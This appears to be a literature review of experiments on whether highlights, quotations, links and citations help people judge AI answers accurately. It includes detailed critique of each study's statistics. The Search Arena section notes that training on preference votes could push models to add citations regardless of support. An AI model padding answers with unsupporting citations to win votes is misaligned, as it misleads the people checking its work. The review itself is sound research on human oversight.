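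Nguyen and colleagues make the same kind of estimate for 17 sets of questions. On average, estimated rater accuracy is about 3.3 points higher with highlights, because the models answered most of the questions correctly. On SpartQA, a set of questions about spatial relations that the models often got wrong, it is about two points lower. The estimates also slightly favour highlights because they include both the effect on raters and an improvement in the models' answers, which became more accurate when the models were asked to mark their facts.

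However, overall accuracy is a poor reason to use these highlights. If more than about 78% of the answers are correct, accepting every answer unread is more accurate than checking with either display. Checking with highlights is the most accurate of the three options only when between 75% and 78% of the answers are correct.

Highlights did not help raters find errors faster either. On the experiment's even mix of correct and wrong answers, raters would catch about 21 errors an hour with or without highlights. But raters with highlights would check more answers in that hour and miss 17 errors, compared with 8 for raters with plain text.

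### How reliable the trade is

The paper gives standard deviations but no significance test. If these measure the spread between raters and the two groups were about the same size, the standard error of the difference is roughly 6 points on correct answers and 7 points on wrong ones. So the 17-point fall in error detection is unlikely to be due to chance, but the 6-point gain on correct answers could easily be. If the true gain were zero, highlights would lower raters' accuracy no matter how good the model was.

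A scoring rule may have exaggerated the fall. When a rater ran out of time, the researchers recorded the judgment as "incorrect", reasoning that a rater who can't verify an answer probably has little confidence in it. Raters with plain text were slower and probably ran out of time more often. If so, the rule would have made them look better at rejecting wrong answers and worse at accepting correct ones, which is the pattern in the table.

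If extra timeouts explain the whole 5.7-point difference on correct answers, raters with plain text would have run out of time on about 7% more of the answers. If that was equally true of wrong answers, the timeout rule would account for only roughly 3 of the 17 points. It could account for more if wrong answers took longer to check, but Nguyen and colleagues do not report how many judgments timed out.

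### What a highlight leaves out

A highlight shows that the model used a fact from the question, which is only part of what makes an answer correct. In the Arash problem, the model left out a subtraction, so no highlight marks it. A rater who follows the colours can confirm that the model copied every number accurately, and may stop there without noticing the omission.

Another accepted answer was to a question about how long a fog bank would take to cover a city. The model marked the right facts and set up the right multiplication, 17 × 241, but gave 4,100 instead of 4,097. Raters without scratch paper would have had to multiply the numbers in their heads.

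Highlights can also draw attention away from facts the model missed. One passage described three field goals that a football player kicked in the fourth quarter. The model highlighted only two of them and answered "two". A rater who read only the highlighted words would have reached the same answer.

This explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not test it. The researchers studied the errors that raters had accepted afterwards, and did not record which words the raters read. They could test the explanation by adding highlights to answers with different kinds of mistakes. If highlights reassure raters about the facts and distract them from the reasoning, they should help raters notice a miscopied number but make them more likely to miss a skipped step.

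AI models that answer questions about images can also show their evidence, as a heat map of the regions they used. *Generating and Evaluating Explanations of Attended and Error-Inducing Input Regions* reports that these maps often mislead people when the model used the right part of the image but still gave the wrong answer.

### Displays that show the calculation

If highlights mislead because they leave out the reasoning, showing each step should work better. Law, Li and colleagues (2026) tested such a display in *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots*, using claims about visitors to a shopping website. One claim is that 31.3% of users leave after adding an item to the cart but before starting checkout. Hovering over the number opens a panel showing that it covers mobile visitors from South Africa and is the difference between the 67.3% who added an item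 and the 36% who went on to checkout.

In each of two experiments, 90 people judged claims with this panel, with the program code behind the claim, or with no explanation. In one experiment, all the claims were correct, and people thought them more accurate with the panel than with no explanation. In the other, which included planted errors, people thought the wrong claims less accurate with the panel than with the code or no explanation. Highlights in the HoT study, by contrast, made people more likely to accept wrong answers. The results may differ because a reader can redo the subtraction from the panel. But Law and colleagues measured how accurate claims seemed, so their results can't be converted into an error detection rate.

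Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, also combined colour with a clearer view of the steps. The team, which shares a member with the HoT study, gave 125 undergraduates ten worked solutions to school mathematics problems. Students saw the solutions in one of four forms:

| Display | Judged correctly | Found the wrong step | Seconds per solution |
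|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 |
| Coloured text, one step at a time | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 |
| Lines of simplified program code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 |
| Diagram of the steps | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 |

All three new displays were significantly more accurate than plain text, and none was significantly faster. (The paper reports an identical overall test result for accuracy, finding the wrong step and time, which is probably a copying error. The separate comparisons between displays do differ.)

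Nine of the ten solutions each student saw were wrong, so a student who rejected everything would have scored 90%, higher than any of the groups. The column for finding the wrong step is better evidence, because a student cannot locate a mistake by rejecting everything. It suggests that the new displays helped students follow the reasoning.

The colours may have contributed little, because the coloured display also put the problem beside the solution, summarised its key numbers and showed one step at a time, and no group had colour alone. Students also had to name the faulty step whenever they rejected a solution, which may have made them read every step, and they had no time limit. Any of these differences could explain why the students did better with colour while the HoT raters missed more errors. Only one solution in ten was correct, so the study provides little evidence about whether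 the displays make people reject correct work.

### Good and bad highlights

The highlights in the HoT study came from a model and varied in quality, but the researchers did not measure the effect of that variation. Ramírez, Baez and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Impact of Text Highlighting in Crowdsourcing Tasks*, controlled it directly. Their workers answered yes-or-no questions about whole texts, so no AI answer was on the screen to influence them. There were three tasks:

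- deciding whether the summary of a scientific paper described a study of people over 60
- deciding whether such a summary described technology for socialising online
- deciding whether an Amazon review was about a book

Other workers had highlighted the reasons for their own answers to these questions. Two researchers sorted the highlights by whether they would help someone decide, give no useful information, or point to the wrong answer. The team used these categories to create groups in which 0%, 33%, 66% or 100% of the texts had useful highlights. Another group saw all the workers' highlights combined, and a comparison group saw none. In total, 1,337 people made 14,085 judgments.

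| | Older adults | Social technology | Book reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median accuracy, no highlights | 67% | 67% | 94% |
| Median accuracy, all highlights useful | 78% | 67% | 94% |
| Median seconds, no highlights | 12.75 | 32.52 | 15.62 |
| Median seconds, fastest group with highlights | 12.41 | 18.51 | 9.45 |

Useful highlights did not significantly improve accuracy over plain text on any task. On the older adults task, the groups did not differ significantly (p = .51), despite an 11-point gain with useful highlights. Useful highlights did save time on the other two tasks. On book reviews, the group with only useful highlights was the fastest, taking about 40% less time than the group with no highlights.

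Poor highlights lowered accuracy most clearly on book reviews. There, the group with 33% useful highlights was significantly less accurate than every other group, including the one whose highlights were all useless, which was also faster. Ramírez and colleagues suggest that people learn to ignore highlights that never help, but find it harder to ignore highlights that sometimes do.

On the social technology task, the group with only useless highlights was the fastest of all, and 43% faster than the group without highlights. Ignoring the highlights can't fully explain this, since it should only have made people as fast as the group without any. Some people may have read less, and the group was significantly less accurate than the one with only useful highlights.

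Misleading highlights also lowered scores far more than irrelevant ones. The researchers scored the social technology answers with F1, which penalises both wrong and missed "yes" answers. F1 was 0.72 without highlights, 0.68 to 0.70 on texts with uninformative highlights, and 0.18 to 0.55 on texts whose highlights pointed to the wrong answer. The size of the drop is uncertain because F1 also depends on how many texts in each subset deserve a "yes". Still, Parrish and colleagues' judges also had more trouble with misleading quotations than with irrelevant ones.

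The team also tried heavier workloads, with useful highlights on 83% of the texts. When each page held six texts instead of three, highlights cut the median decision time by 44%, from 23.4 to 13.1 seconds. When the task had twice as many pages, highlights cut the median time by 34%. Median accuracy was 67% throughout.

However, the comparison on the six-text pages is flawed because only 23% of the people assigned to plain text went ahead with the task, compared with 41% of those assigned to highlights. Highlights evidently made the work look easier, and the people who stayed without them may have been more committed. This could have hidden an improvement in accuracy from highlights and exaggerated the time saving.

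### Who chooses the highlights

Combining highlights from several people is one way to remove bad ones. Ramírez and colleagues highlighted a word if at least a third of the workers had marked it, and used a stronger colour for words that more workers had marked. On all three tasks, F1 was 0.01 to 0.015 higher with these combined highlights than with plain text.

Highlights chosen by software did worse. The team used three language models from 2018 and 2019, and only 18 to 62% of their highlights were useful, depending on the model and task. In another experiment with 1,035 people, F1 was lower with each model's highlights than with plain text on every task. The question-answering model highlighted something even when the text contained nothing relevant, so its highlight could wrongly suggest, for example, that an unrelated paper was about socialising online. These models are long outdated,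 but any system that must always return evidence could have the same fault.

Models from 2025 and 2026 are much better at finding relevant text, but their quotations are still sometimes inexact or incomplete. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) tested whether models could support each claim in a medical answer with an exact quotation that was sufficient on its own. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so only 24.9% of the time, largely because it did not copy the source exactly. Claude Opus 5 copied accurately but often left out context needed to confirm the claim. Software can easily catch copying errors, but it is harder to detect when an accurate quotation is too short.

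### Quotations on screen and read aloud

In the highlighting experiments, raters in every group had the full text. In *Do Explanations Help Users Detect Errors in Open-Domain QA?*, González, Bansal and colleagues (2021) instead compared giving people quotations with giving them no evidence. They also tested whether reading the evidence or hearing it made a difference, since many people ask voice assistants questions.

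The questions came from real Google searches, and a 2020 system answered them from Wikipedia. The researchers recruited 525 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk and put 75 in each of seven groups. Each worker accepted or rejected 40 answers, half of them wrong, and was not allowed to look anything up. Workers earned 15 cents for accepting a correct answer and lost 15 cents for accepting a wrong one. Rejecting an answer had no effect on pay.

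Two groups heard answers without evidence, and one of these also heard the system's confidence, such as "41 percent". Along with the answer, the other five groups got the title of the Wikipedia article and either the sentence containing the answer, the surrounding paragraph, or a one-sentence summary written by a person. An earlier version of the paper, *Human Evaluation of Spoken vs. Visual Explanations for Open-Domain QA* (2020), gives the times.

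| What workers got | Accuracy | Wrong answers accepted | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken answer | 57.2% | | 10.2 |
| Spoken answer and confidence | 68.1% | 40% | 9.4 |
| The same, with a spoken summary | 71.3% | | 24.4 |
| The same, with a spoken sentence | 75.6% | 34% | 24.3 |
| The same, with a spoken paragraph | 70.4% | | 44.9 |
| Answer, confidence and sentence on screen | 74.7% | 32% | 10.4 |
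| Answer, confidence and paragraph on screen | 77.6% | 30% | 16.1 |

The cleanest comparison is between the spoken answer with confidence and the same answer followed by a quoted sentence. Adding the sentence raised accuracy by 7.5 points (p < .01). Workers accepted fewer wrong answers and about 9 points more of the correct ones (calculated from the table). The highlights in the HoT study, by contrast, only made raters more accepting. One likely reason for the difference is that the quotation gave workers new information, while the HoT raters already had every fact.

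Longer evidence helped only people who read it. A spoken paragraph took 30 to 40 seconds, and listeners were no more accurate with it than with confidence alone. Accuracy was 7.2 points higher when people read the same paragraph on a screen than when they heard it (p < .01). Readers can skip to the relevant words or reread them, while listeners have to keep up. Nearly 65% of those who heard the paragraph thought it was too long, while more than 85% of those who read it thought the length was right.

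Workers who listened were less accurate with the summary than with the quoted sentence (p < .01), even though the two took equally long to hear and the summary contained more relevant information. González and colleagues suggest that packing more facts into the same time made the summary harder to follow.

On screen, the paragraph scored 2.9 points higher than the sentence, but the difference was not significant. No group saw an answer on screen without evidence, so the study doesn't measure how much a written quotation adds. Comparing the screen groups with people who heard the spoken answer would mix the effect of the quotation with the effect of reading instead of listening.

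The choice of questions probably made quotations look more useful than they would be in practice. The researchers removed questions where the system gave the right answer but quoted irrelevant text. In ordinary use, a careful rater might reject such a correct answer because the quotation is irrelevant.

About 40% of the people who read the paragraph and gave useful feedback asked for highlights on the important parts, and González and colleagues expected these to help. *QED* (2020) had tested highlights that linked words in a question to the matching words in a passage. Raters judged 50 correct and 50 wrong answers, and González and colleagues describe the improvement in the raters' accuracy as marginal. People had made those highlights by hand, so an automatic system of the time might have done worse.

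### Quotations that seem to fit

González and colleagues also looked at the questions on which workers most often accepted a wrong answer. In 60 to 65% of these cases, the quotation made the answer plausible without confirming it. For example, the system named Saint Anthony of Padua as the patron saint of adoptive parents, but the correct answer is Saint William of Perth. The quoted sentence described Anthony as a Portuguese priest and friar but didn't mention adoption.

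In another 30 to 35% of cases, the quotation shared words with the question. For example, the system answered 30 when asked how many teams play in baseball's National League. Its quotation says that 30 teams play in the National League and the American League together, with 15 in each. Many workers seem to have stopped reading or listening after "30 teams play in the National League", before they reached the correct answer.

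Workers tended to be misled by the same questions, about 30% of the set, so a majority vote among workers would remove few of these mistakes.

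## Sources, trust and confidence

People can become surer of an answer because it cites a source, even if they never open it. Links or citations raised confidence or trust in all three experiments that tested them. In one, which used relevant links, people also caught more of the AI's mistakes (32% instead of 22%). The other two included broken or irrelevant links but measured only how trustworthy people thought the answer was, so they can't show whether such links lead people to accept more wrong answers.

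### Confidence and accuracy both rise

In August 2024, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues asked 308 people eight factual questions with two possible answers each, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil (*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, 2025). They deliberately chose questions that fewer than half of the people in an earlier test had got right.

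For each question, people saw an answer from "Theta", a fictional AI. GPT-4o had written the answers in advance, and half of them were wrong. An answer could come with a paragraph of explanation, three links, both or neither, and each person saw every combination once with a right answer and once with a wrong one. People could open the links, but the researchers asked them not to search the web themselves.

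| | Answer only | With explanation | With links | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when the AI was right | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | 21.8% | 17.2% | 31.8% | 23.1% |
| Overall accuracy | 44.5% | 47.7% | 52.6% | 51.5% |
| Confidence when the AI was right (1 to 7) | 4.55 | 5.26 | 5.50 | 5.83 |
| Confidence when the AI was wrong (1 to 7) | 4.92 | 5.47 | 5.43 | 5.61 |
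| Minutes per question when the AI was right | 1.05 | 1.08 | 1.24 | 1.30 |
| Minutes per question when the AI was wrong | 0.89 | 1.05 | 1.39 | 1.44 |

(Overall accuracy is the average of the first two rows.)

When there was no explanation, links raised the error detection rate (second row) by 10 points. The standard error of that difference is about 3.5 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The 6-point gain on right answers could be. In earlier experiments, explanations and highlights helped people accept right answers but made them worse at catching wrong ones, whereas links seem to have helped with both.

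Links added about 11 seconds per question when the AI was right and 30 seconds when it was wrong. At those speeds, a person would catch about seven errors an hour with or without links, but would miss fewer with them.

Links also raised confidence when the AI was wrong, from 4.92 to 5.43, even though people with links still accepted 68% of the wrong answers. Kim and colleagues do not report confidence separately for people's right and wrong judgments, so it's unclear how much of the increase was misplaced. Overall accuracy was barely better than the 50% expected from guessing, because the questions were ones people tend to get wrong.

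Adding an explanation to the links raised people's accuracy by 6.5 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 8.7 when the AI was wrong. The explanation therefore improves overall accuracy only if the AI is right more than about 57% of the time (8.7/15.2). Most current models would be well above that on ordinary factual questions, though links alone would still be better for finding mistakes.

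Goyal and colleagues found a similar pattern when they gave people a missing paragraph of background. It helped people catch more wrong answers, but also seemed to make them surer of their wrong judgments. Confidence in right judgments rose too, from 4.05 to 4.49 out of 5. Overall accuracy rose slightly, but this could be chance (p = .14).

Like the increase in wrong judgments, this increase misses the researchers' corrected threshold for significance. Its p value of .08 is puzzling, because the increase is about six times the standard error implied by their figures. If both increases are real, the paragraph had a mixed effect on calibration, because people became surer of their mistakes but the gap in confidence between right and wrong judgments also widened slightly, from 0.50 to 0.60 points.

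People in that study were fairly confident even without the paragraph they needed. One participant noticed that some questions were about two things while the article covered only one, but chose "certain" because the AI was usually right.

### Whether the links' content or presence mattered

When people in Kim and colleagues' experiment had links, they opened at least one in only 25.8% of cases. This lets us estimate how much of the effect came from the linked pages' content. The table combines answers with and without explanations.

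| | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No links shown | 72.7% | 19.5% |
| Links shown, none opened | 74.8% | 24.2% |
| Links shown, at least one opened | 81.7% | 37.0% |

When the AI was wrong, links raised accuracy by about 8 percentage points on average. People opened a link in a quarter of these cases. If everyone would have scored 19.5% without links, those cases account for 4.4 of the points, and the cases in which people opened nothing account for the other 3.5. The 3.5 points could be due to chance, and people who opened links may have differed from those who didn't. For example, someone who already suspects that the answer is wrong may see no need to check.

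Kim and colleagues suggest that links may have encouraged slower, more careful thinking, but people who had links and opened none spent only about four seconds longer per question than people without links (1.08 minutes compared with about 1.02). What the linked pages said is a simpler explanation for most of the gain in accuracy, and 45 participants wrote that they had rejected Theta's answer when a source contradicted it.

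When the AI was right and gave no explanation, links raised average confidence by 0.95 points on a seven-point scale, but people opened them only 28% of the time. If confidence had risen only in those cases, it would have had to rise by about 3.4 points. It is much more likely that links also reassured people who never opened them. Several participants wrote that the mere presence of sources made an answer more credible.

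The comparison may exaggerate how much links reassure people, because everyone saw answers both with and without links. Some people treated missing links as a warning, and 29 said they had rejected answers for this reason. They might not have noticed the missing links if none of the answers had any.

The researchers took the links from Perplexity, an AI search engine, and chose three at random from the five to ten it returned for each answer. They found that all the pages were real and relevant, and that most of the information was accurate. This was true even of the links for wrong answers, which they found by asking Perplexity why the wrong answer was correct. A rater who opened one of those links could often find the fact that refuted the answer.

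Kim and colleagues expect that irrelevant or broken links would not help, and might do harm by making a wrong answer look well supported, but they did not test this. To separate the effect of a link's content from the effect of its presence, an experiment would have to attach relevant links to some answers and irrelevant links to others, then compare how many wrong answers people accept in each case.

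### Confidence rises and accuracy does not

Explanations in the same experiment raised average confidence by 0.63 points, almost as much as links did, but the 3-point rise in overall accuracy could easily be due to chance. When the AI was wrong, people with an explanation were more confident in their answers than people without one, but no more accurate.

People were also less likely to ask a follow-up question when a wrong answer came with an explanation or links. Kim and colleagues asked people after each question whether they would like to ask Theta anything else. When Theta was wrong, 65% wrote a follow-up question if it gave only an answer, 47% if it included links, and 28% if it included an explanation. The explanations apparently satisfied many people who would otherwise have kept asking.

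Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. The one for the Brazil question stated that more than two thirds of South Americans live there, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is about half. People were right 30.3% of the time with these three explanations, compared with 16.7% for the other nine (p = .002). Because there were only three, the difference may partly reflect easier questions, but raters in Si and colleagues' study also used contradictions to catch mistakes.

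Raters' confidence can also stay the same while their accuracy varies. In the experiment by Irons and colleagues, raters given AI explanations missed far more errors than those given the full article, but were just as confident. Raters' confidence is therefore a poor measure of whether a display helps them.

### Trust rises and accuracy is not measured

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, tested random citations. In March 2024, 303 people each typed ten of their own questions into a website, and GPT-4 answered in up to three sentences. Each person saw the same number of citations with every answer, either zero, one or five. The citations were numbers, and hovering over one showed a web address.

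Some people got addresses from a Google search related to the answer, while others got unrelated addresses from earlier participants' questions. After each answer, people rated their trust from 1 to 10.

Average trust was 7.73 with no citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five was not significant, so one citation may be enough for people to see that an answer has a source. In Parrish and colleagues' study, by contrast, each extra quotation moved judges further towards an option.

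In a regression that adjusted for age, education and similar factors, citations raised trust by 0.39 points, and making them random lowered it by 0.27. By these estimates, trust was only about 0.13 points higher with random citations than with none. Ding and colleagues conclude that even random citations increase trust, but they do not test whether that difference is statistically significant.

The 0.27-point penalty is hard to explain. A random citation looked the same as a relevant one until someone moved the mouse over it, and people did so for only 9.8% of the answers. Trust in those answers would need to fall by about 2.7 points for them alone to produce the penalty. But trust in answers whose random citations people had checked averaged 7.55, less than a point below the average for all answers with citations.

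Ding and colleagues tested whether a bad citation made people more suspicious of later answers and found no significant change. The people who got random citations may have been less trusting to begin with. The regression treats all ten ratings from one person as independent, which makes both the differences between groups and the 0.39-point gain from citations look more certain than they are.

People reported lower trust in answers whose citations they had checked. When they checked random citations, they trusted the answer no more than one with no citations (7.55 and 7.73, p = .38). However, people chose which answers to check, and they may have checked the ones they already doubted. Ding and colleagues favour this reading, drawing on the philosopher Annette Baier's idea that trusting someone means not monitoring them.

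Nobody graded GPT-4's answers, so the study can't show whether the extra trust was a mistake. If most of the answers were right, the people who trusted them more may have been better calibrated than the sceptics.

*Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) had a much larger sample but the same limitation. In March and April 2024, 4,927 Americans read Google's AI-generated answers to nine search queries on topics such as gun control, vaccines and inflation. One group saw the answers with clickable references and another saw the same wording without them. Both groups rated how accurate, believable, unbiased, complete and trustworthy each answer was.

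References raised the average rating by 0.09 points on a seven-point scale, which is a small effect. It is also less certain than the p value below .001 in the main analysis suggests, because that analysis treats nine ratings from one person as independent. When Li and Aral checked the result by repeatedly reassigning people to groups at random, the p value was .03.

They also replaced some references with bad ones and found no significant fall in trust. The bad references were often harder for readers to notice than this suggests, because they replaced only one link per answer. The bad link was broken in five of the answers and led to an irrelevant page in two.

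| Bad link | Change in trust | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Broken (five answers) | −0.02 | −0.05 to 0.01 |
| Irrelevant (two answers) | −0.01 | −0.14 to 0.12 |

(The intervals are calculated from the reported standard errors.)

A single broken link evidently does not cancel the 0.09-point gain from references. The interval for irrelevant links is too wide to tell whether they cancel it. The result is strong evidence that people overlook one broken link among several, but it doesn't show that they would trust an answer whose links were all bad.

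Two of Google's answers were wrong. When asked how governments fight inflation, Google's AI included higher spending and tax cuts in its answer, which are remedies for deflation, and cited an article called "7 Ways Governments Fight Deflation". People who saw the references trusted this answer significantly more than people who saw the same text without them, even though a reference pointed to the mistake. The other wrong answer said that people aged 19 to 26 should get a tetanus booster every ten years, but the article it cited recommends this for a much wider age range. References did not significantly raise trust in that answer.

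Li and Aral also tested a display that coloured statements orange if online evidence conflicted with them, and sometimes green if it agreed. This lowered trust by 0.16 points, more than references raised it, and people spent five seconds less on each page. Lower trust does not always make people check more carefully, contrary to what Baier's idea would predict, perhaps because some people dismiss an answer and move on.

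### Citations and votes for the better answer

Developers often collect preferences instead of trust ratings. For *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected over 12,000 votes between March and May 2025 on a public website where people put a question to two anonymous AI models with web search and chose the answer they preferred.

They estimated how much each feature of an answer was associated with winning, using a Bradley–Terry model. In this model, an answer that leads its rival by *x* on some feature, and is otherwise equal, wins with probability

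1 / (1 + e^(−*βx*)),

where *β* is the strength of the association. For the number of citations *β* was 0.209, so an answer one unit ahead on the paper's normalised scale would win about 55% of the time.

For about 800 conversations, an AI system also read the cited pages and labelled each citation as supporting the claim, irrelevant to it or contradicting it. People appeared to give irrelevant citations almost as much credit as supporting ones. The *β* was 0.27 for irrelevant citations and 0.29 for supporting ones, or a win rate of roughly 57% for both. Contradicting citations had no significant association with votes.

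Answer length could also explain the result, since longer answers won more often (*β* = 0.334) and have room for more citations. The AI's labels may be unreliable too. GPT-4o and human judges often disagreed about citation support in the TREC evaluation, and if the labels here mixed up supporting and irrelevant citations, the two would look more alike than they are. Many of the "irrelevant" pages were on a related topic or came close to supporting the claim, so a voter who opened one might still have found it useful.

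Miroyan and colleagues stress that the analysis is correlational and that votes reflect personal preference, not correctness. But developers can train models on such votes. If voters do reward citations even when the citations don't support the claims, training would encourage models to add more citations regardless of support, which is close to what the WebGPT team warned about.

### Who opens sources

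Rates of checking were low overall but varied widely between people. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link, while 45 opened at least one every time they could. In Ding and colleagues' study, 42% of the participants who saw citations checked at least one, though checking meant only looking at the web address. Participants were more likely to check if they had five citations (59 of 101) than if they had one (24 of 96).

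In Kim and colleagues' experiment, people were no more likely to open links for wrong answers than for right ones. Without an explanation, they opened links for 28.2% of right answers and 27.9% of wrong ones. With an explanation, the rates were 25.0% and 22.1%. Explanations may have discouraged checking slightly, but the difference was not significant (p = .086).

Being watched probably makes people check more. In an earlier study by Kim and colleagues, 16 people thought aloud on a video call while using ChatGPT, and they opened sources 63.8% of the time when they had them. In 4 of the 30 cases where someone checked a source, they still ended up agreeing with a wrong answer.

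Habits may also change during a long task. Li and Aral found that references initially led people to spend more time on each page, but the difference shrank after the first three answers. Ding and colleagues saw no such decline over ten questions. Raters who judge hundreds of answers a week may be more likely to stop looking at references, but neither study lasted long enough to test this.

In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) used a more natural setting to study whether people choose to check a chatbot's answers. They gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions and a chatbot based on GPT-4.1, a 2025 model. The chatbot was wrong on half of the questions and always gave links. Participants could search the web or use other AI tools, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

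Links from the chatbot made up only 1% of the pages people visited, not counting AI tools. Those who wanted to check an answer almost always looked elsewhere. This may be sensible, since a chatbot's wrong answer may cite the page the mistake came from. Counting clicks on the chatbot's links can therefore underestimate how much people check its answers.

Whether people checked the chatbot's answers depended mainly on their existing attitudes, such as their general trust in chatbots, and less on the answers themselves. Some checked regardless of the question, and others accepted the answers by default. People still accepted wrong answers even though a search button was on the screen, and they did so more often when the chatbot used a warm tone, with emojis and openings such as "Amazing question!", than when its tone was neutral.

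The study may understate how many people never check, because Yazan and colleagues removed participants who agreed with the chatbot every time and finished in under five minutes, along with some who gave nearly identical ratings throughout and consulted nothing. They had good reason to suspect these people weren't trying, but paid raters can behave the same way.

People who consulted another AI tool tended to be more accurate, while those who searched the web did not. The choice of questions may explain this. For each question, the researchers had the chatbot give the most common misleading answer from search results, so people who searched the web were likely to find the same mistake. For instance, when asked which man-eating animal had killed the most people, the chatbot sometimes named the *Anopheles* mosquito instead of a single tigress from Champawat in India. A rater who finds the same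 error on a second page has more reason to feel confident in the wrong answer.

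## Specialists and novices

Most participants in the experiments so far were crowdworkers, students or other volunteers judging subjects they did not know well. Specialists might need attached evidence less, or might use it better. The few experiments on specialists suggest that knowing the subject protects only weakly against a wrong answer with a plausible source. In a 2026 study, dermatologists abandoned 15 of 23 right answers when they thought a quoted passage supported the AI's wrong one.

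A specialist may know the subject, be practised at checking claims against sources, or be used to the AI tool, but not necessarily all three. A dermatologist, for example, may have little practice at checking citations. An experiment on quiz players comes closest to a direct comparison of specialists and novices, but its two groups differed in all three respects.

### Quiz players with an AI teammate

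In Quizbowl, a question appears one word at a time and gives clues to a single answer, starting with the hardest. A player can press a buzzer at any point but must then answer. A right answer earns ten points and wins the question, and a wrong one loses five.

Players buzz when they think they have heard enough, and their answer shows whether they were right. Someone who answers correctly after 40% of the words has done better than someone who needs 90%. If *p* is the chance of being right, a guess gains points on average when 10*p* > 5(1 − *p*), or when *p* is above one third. Waiting for easier clues raises *p*, but an opponent may answer first.

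Feng and Boyd-Graber (2018), in *What can AI do for me?*, gave players an AI teammate. As the question appeared, a search program compared it with Wikipedia pages and old quiz questions, and guessed the answer that belonged to the closest match. The human decided when to buzz and what to answer. The screen could show:

- the program's ten best guesses, with scores
- evidence, meaning short extracts from the texts that matched the top guess
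- highlights on the words in the question that had produced the match

When evidence and highlights appeared together, the highlights also marked the matching words in the extracts. The researchers used 160 new questions and switched each display on or off at random, which gave eight combinations. They analysed 1,983 answers from 30 Quizbowl enthusiasts and 600 from 30 novices on Amazon Mechanical Turk.

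Evidence improved novices' accuracy more than any other single display, while highlights helped experts most. Seeing both further improved accuracy for experts but not for novices. Feng and Boyd-Graber suggest that experts know when they can safely look away from the question, whereas novices may have had too much to read.

One question described an essay whose author had refused to pay a poll tax in protest at the Mexican-American War. The program found a passage about Henry David Thoreau's refusal to pay, which points to his essay *Civil Disobedience*. Three experts who saw the passage answered correctly before the question was half over. Among experts who did not see it, the earliest correct answer came 72% of the way through.

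Overall, the displays affected experts' accuracy less than novices', perhaps because experts trusted their own guesses more. Novices without help buzzed much later than experts. With help, they buzzed at about the same point as experts but were still less accurate. Feng and Boyd-Graber conclude that novices trusted the program too much and that experts were better at ignoring its bad suggestions.

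Experts could also reject correct suggestions. The program correctly guessed Copernicus, with an extract stating that the preface to his book "was not actually by him". This matched the question's mention of a preface written by someone else, but three experts rejected the guess and gave wrong answers. The researchers suspect that the word "not" confused them.

The two groups also played under different rules. Experts competed against each other, while novices played alone, so they could have waited for the easiest clues. Some novices may have buzzed early because the displays seemed to settle the question and they wanted to finish the job. Buzzing early for those reasons would still show trust in the program, but it makes novices' timing hard to compare with experts'.

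The estimates for novices are also uncertain. The statistical model had a separate term for every player, question and combination of displays, about 200 in all, but was fitted to only 600 answers. The expert data is larger, but seven people who played every question supplied 1,120 of the 1,983 answers. The model also compares accuracy at the same point in a question. Displays made novices buzz earlier, when they had seen fewer clues, so their accuracy over whole games may have risen by less than the model's estimates.

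### Reviewers of clinical trials

Researchers who write systematic reviews, which combine the results of all the trials on a medical question, have to judge whether flaws in each trial could have distorted its result. They call this assessing the risk of bias. They usually record a quotation from the trial report to justify each rating, so they routinely check claims against text.

Soboczenski, Trikalinos and colleagues (2019), in *Machine learning to help researchers evaluate biases in clinical trials*, tested the program RobotReviewer on 41 volunteers. All but five had completed at least one review, and 15 had completed more than ten. Each volunteer assessed four articles in random order, two from scratch and two with RobotReviewer's suggested ratings and highlighted text. They rated each article's risk of bias as "low" or "high or unclear" in four areas, such as whether the patients and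 staff knew who was getting which treatment.

The average time per article fell from 824 to 755 seconds, or 8%. After adjusting for differences between people, the researchers estimated a reduction of 25% (95% confidence interval 8 to 38%). The adjusted estimate is larger because it measures proportional changes, which gives less weight to a few very long assessments. It better reflects the time a typical reviewer would save on a typical article, but the 8% is closer to the reduction in a team's total hours.

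Reviewers kept 301 of the 328 suggested ratings. They left the highlighted text unchanged in 202 cases, edited it in 113 and replaced it in 13. Soboczenski and colleagues take the edits as a sign that reviewers were reading critically. But reviewers changed the text in 38% of cases and the rating in only 8%, so they often kept the suggested rating even when they changed the text.

The researchers did not measure whether the final ratings were right. They had found RobotReviewer less accurate than people in earlier tests, so some of the 301 accepted ratings were probably wrong. The articles came from published Cochrane reviews, which normally include risk-of-bias ratings that the researchers could have used as reference labels. They also did not report results separately for more and less experienced reviewers. One participant worried that reviewers "would only focus on suggested text, not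 full text".

A later trial did measure accuracy, during real reviews (Arno, Wallace and colleagues, *A randomised trial of integrated machine-learning for systematic review 'Risk of bias'*). Two people independently assessed each clinical trial, and one of them, chosen at random, got a form pre-filled by RobotReviewer. A third person, who did not know which form had been pre-filled, settled the final rating.

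*Accuracy and Efficiency of Machine Learning-Assisted Risk-of-Bias Assessments* (2022) reports results from the seven of 15 participating review teams that finished, covering 145 clinical trials. Assessments were accurate 88.8% of the time with machine learning assistance and 90.2% without it, and the interval for the difference runs from a loss of 9.3 percentage points to a gain of 6.5. Assistance saved an average of 1.4 minutes, but the interval runs from 5.2 minutes saved to 2.4 minutes lost, so the result is too imprecise to confirm or contradict the earlier 25% figure.

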